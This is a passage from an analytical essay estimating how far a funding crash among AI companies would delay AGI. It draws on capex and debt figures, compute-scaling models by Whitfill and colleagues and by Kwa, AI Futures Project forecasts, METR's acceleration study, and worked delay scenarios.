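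Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past year was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Their existing businesses still generated enough cash to cover the past year's spending, but in the most recent quarter three of the four spent more than they took in. If lenders withdrew in a credit crisis, the group could probably keep spending near the past year's level, but would struggle to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

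Shareholders have already reacted badly to the spending, but the companies have not changed their plans in response. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, the worst trading day in its history, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Alphabet kept its spending plan for the year and still expects a significant increase in 2027. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but this was because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

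Borrowing now pays for more of the expansion. The Chinese financial news report *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (金融界, 2026) puts bond sales by large cloud companies and data-centre developers at nearly $368 billion for the year to late October, more than six times the figure for the same period of 2025. Estimates of all AI-related debt issued in 2026 range from $599 billion to more than $680 billion, according to *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

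The large cloud companies' earnings have so far grown almost as much as their debt. Since the end of 2024 they have added $365 billion of debt and $323 billion of annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, according to the Chinese news report *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (中财网, 2026). The report forecasts that their free cash flow will fall to minus $200 billion in 2027 before recovering. Lenders have become more selective, and Oracle, which rents computing capacity to AI developers, has to pay a larger premium to borrow.

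AI developers depend more heavily on new investors. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in a filing for its stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate and excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the commitments is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, and that some payments run until 2045.

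Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. A funding crash would therefore threaten its current compute less than its planned expansion, which requires much higher revenue or new capital. OpenAI's growth looks less secure. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

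A crash among AI developers would also hurt the companies that fund their AI investment from cash flow. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft earn part of their cash by renting compute to these developers. If investors stopped funding the developers, the cloud companies would lose revenue just as lenders were becoming more cautious.

### A government as the buyer

If private investment fell short, a government could pay for some of the compute. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. The estimate assumes that the project combines private AI chips and receives the same share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of Apollo, about $244 billion a year.

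The project would control the equivalent of about 27 million H100s and need 7.4 gigawatts of power. Developers of gas plants already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. Even without new money, combining the existing chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

The estimate assumes political support and does not predict that a project will happen. Epoch AI also warns that a war over Taiwan, one possible reason to start such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. It adds that engineers would need time for test runs before attempting a run that large.

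Funding on the scale of the Apollo program would replace only about a third of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026. It could support one very large training run, but not the whole industry's purchases and experiments. If a project started in 2027 and took as long as Epoch AI assumed, it would finish its training run around 2030. Private spending would have produced a run of the same size by about then if it stayed on trend.

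## How far a funding crash would move the dates

Whitfill and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how slower compute growth affects AI progress, though they forecast time horizons instead of AGI. In their model, an AI's time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to the economics-of-ideas equation, with its constants *λ* and *β*. Write *C* for training compute, *A* for algorithmic efficiency, *E* for experimental compute and *g* for a yearly growth rate on a log scale. Once algorithmic progress has settled,

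$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow at one rate, *g*, and the equations combine:

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

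Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that *ε* is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons.

To test whether *ε* is constant, the three researchers compared models that share algorithms but differ in training compute, using two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If *ε* is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on log scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Meta had trained its small and large models on the same amount of data, which wastes some of the large models' compute. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

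This test holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether they would improve more slowly if experiments stopped growing. Much of the projected delay depends on the assumption that they would. By the paper's estimates, algorithms supply almost half of the growth in effective compute. If they kept improving at the same rate, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about a quarter instead of a half.

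### A slowdown on OpenAI's own figures

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's internal projection of its compute spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In the model, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after 2028.

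The fit also levels off slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Counting human researchers as an input makes much less difference. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. But this assumes that research labour grows only as fast as OpenAI's staff, about 1.6× a year. The model excludes a software intelligence explosion, so it would underestimate progress if AI did a fast-growing share of the research.

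OpenAI's compute grows every year in the projection, so none of this describes a crash. The projection also starts from a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months, and they have since grown faster. According to the LessWrong post *METR have released time horizons 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The revised time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 5 hours 20 minutes. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. At 131 days each, that would happen around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins.

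The faster trend may itself have depended on compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same revision, puts recent growth at about 10× a year and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Developers could expand that kind of training very quickly while it was cheap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported no such slowdown as of November 2026 in the abilities that matter for AI research, though these were becoming harder to measure.

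### Models in which AI does the research

Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters and includes the labour that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. As AI automates a share *f* of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*). At 50% automation each researcher counts as two, and at 90% as ten. In the model, compute growth drops to about 2× a year after 2029 and keeps falling, but the median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

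Funding still matters despite that early date, because compute has 65% to 88% of the weight in Kwa's equation for research output and most of its fast growth comes before the slowdown. With every parameter at the middle of its range, the model reaches 99% automation in early 2033. If spending freezes from 2027 through 2029 while chips improve 1.3× a year and hiring continues, the date moves to around the end of 2035. The delay is nearly as long as the freeze because compute grows more slowly in the 2030s, so developers need longer to make up the lost compute.

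Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his example of a stall, growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, but there are also no breakthroughs and labs find nothing new worth spending on.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more detailed, and software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations. It moved the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 in the group's April 2025 model to December 2031. The group attributed about one year of that shift to slower projected growth in compute and staff together, and about another year to counting experiment compute as an input. Compute never stops growing in this forecast, so these revisions are little help in estimating the effect of a crash.

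The group's dates have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central inputs were a present speedup of 2×, a gain over unaided work that doubles every five months, and a speedup of 20× for the Automated Coder, which together give a date of about May 2028.

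The group's forecasts moved much further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", and its November dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A funding crash would not be deliberate, but it would keep developers from going as fast as the technology allows, so these dates are best read as assuming continued funding. If the dates are right, a crash would have little time to delay AGI, because developers have already bought or started building most of the compute they will use in 2027.

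### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

The November update relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

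Estimates of the acceleration run from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4× when the data include other labs' models. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A crash would also affect the compute developers use for experiments, not just training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Once he accounts for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His argument rests partly on Anthropic's incentives, but he identifies the gap in METR's public case.

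Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Halving research compute would slow software progress by 27%, and a developer would need 1.8 times as much effective labour to make up for it. After three years of frozen spending, compute in the background example would be one-eighth of its trend level, and making up for that would take about 5.5 times as much effective labour.

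AI might supply that much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers by perhaps 10× to double overall progress, and staff informally report a speedup of about 12×. But she points out that researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Unless compute grows faster too, the speedup has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. AIs that do research also need chips, so a developer short of compute would have to choose between running more of them and running their experiments.

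I think this evidence makes the strictest version of Whitfill and colleagues' assumption unlikely, because AI labour now seems to contribute a good deal to algorithmic progress. But it doesn't show that progress would continue at the same speed without more compute. Anthropic's acceleration happened while its compute spending grew about 4× a year, and nobody has yet observed a leading developer automate its research on a fixed stock of chips.

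### Two crashes, worked through

The background example, in which AGI is five years away and spending doubles every year, gives a range for the delay. In the first case, compute falls to half its trend level and then grows at the old rate. This might happen if a developer lost its financing and gave up half the capacity it rents. Effective compute falls by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and at the normal growth rate of 1.11 orders of magnitude a year, the developer regains that in about three months. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, the delay is about nine months, because the developer is back where it was when it last had that much compute.

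In a longer crash, spending stays level for three years and then resumes doubling. Compute ends up 0.9 orders of magnitude short, which delays AGI by about ten months if algorithms improve as before. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the three years bring only about ten months' worth of normal progress, and AGI arrives a little over two years late.

| | Delay if algorithms improve as before | Delay if algorithms slow with compute |
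|---|---|---|
| Compute halves once, then grows as before | 3 months | 9 months |
| Spending frozen for three years | 10 months | just over 2 years |
| Total compute flat for three years | 13 months | about 3 years |
| Spending frozen permanently | about 2 years | 8 to 13 years |

In the first three rows, growth returns to its old rate but spending never catches up with its old trend. If investors made up the shortfall before AGI was due, most of the delay would disappear. If growth returned at a lower rate, as Kwa assumes for the 2030s, the delay would be longer. The calculations also apply the freeze to compute immediately, although data centres already under construction would keep adding chips for a year or two.

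A permanent freeze would delay AGI far more than a three-year freeze because the shortfall would keep growing. After a three-year freeze, developers would remain a fixed amount behind where they would have been, so a forecaster who expected AGI in twenty years would add about the same delay as one who expected it in five.

The delay also depends on when the crash happens. A three-year freeze that begins only a year before AGI would have arrived delays it by about four months if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and by 8 to 15 months, depending on *β*, if algorithmic progress depends on compute. The delay in the second case is no longer than that because algorithmic progress takes time to slow and AGI arrives before the freeze ends.

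Informal estimates of a crash's effect fall in a similar range. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, has suggested that a crash might leave compute in 2031 at as little as a third of what it would otherwise be. In the background example, a threefold shortfall causes a delay of five months if algorithms keep improving and fourteen months if their improvement depends on compute.

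Todd estimates a larger slowdown after 2028, but he means a lasting one, caused by limits on chips and power as well as money. He expects very fast progress for the next year or so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, which has the company's research almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. On either view, a crash in 2028 would probably come too late to delay the automation of AI research, though it could still limit the compute available to the automated researchers.

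### What a crash would reveal

These estimates of delay include only the effect of losing compute. Depending on its cause, a crash can also be evidence about how hard AGI is to build. If investors withdraw because new models disappoint them, AGI was probably further off than people thought, even without the loss of compute. Forecasters would learn almost nothing about this from a crash caused by rising interest rates.

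Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be five or fifteen years away, for an average of ten, and that a crash caused by disappointing models is three times as likely if the answer is fifteen. After such a crash, the chance of fifteen years rises to 75% and the average rises by two and a half years to 12.5, before counting any lost compute. That increase is larger than the delay from a three-year freeze in the background example. A crash caused by interest rates is about equally likely in both cases, so it changes the average only by the delay from lost compute.

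A forecaster who has already moved their dates because a new model was weak should not move them again when AI companies' share prices fall for the same reason, since that would count the same news twice. The fall is new evidence only if investors know something the forecaster doesn't, such as how many customers are cancelling contracts.

Revenue can help tell the two kinds of crash apart. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that he would treat revenue growth of 4× or more in 2026 as evidence for an earlier date, and growth of 2× or less as evidence for a later one. If lenders pulled back while revenue was still growing 4× a year, debt or interest rates would be the more likely explanation. If revenue had stalled first, a forecaster would have to ask whether customers had found the models less useful than expected or had only switched to cheaper ones.
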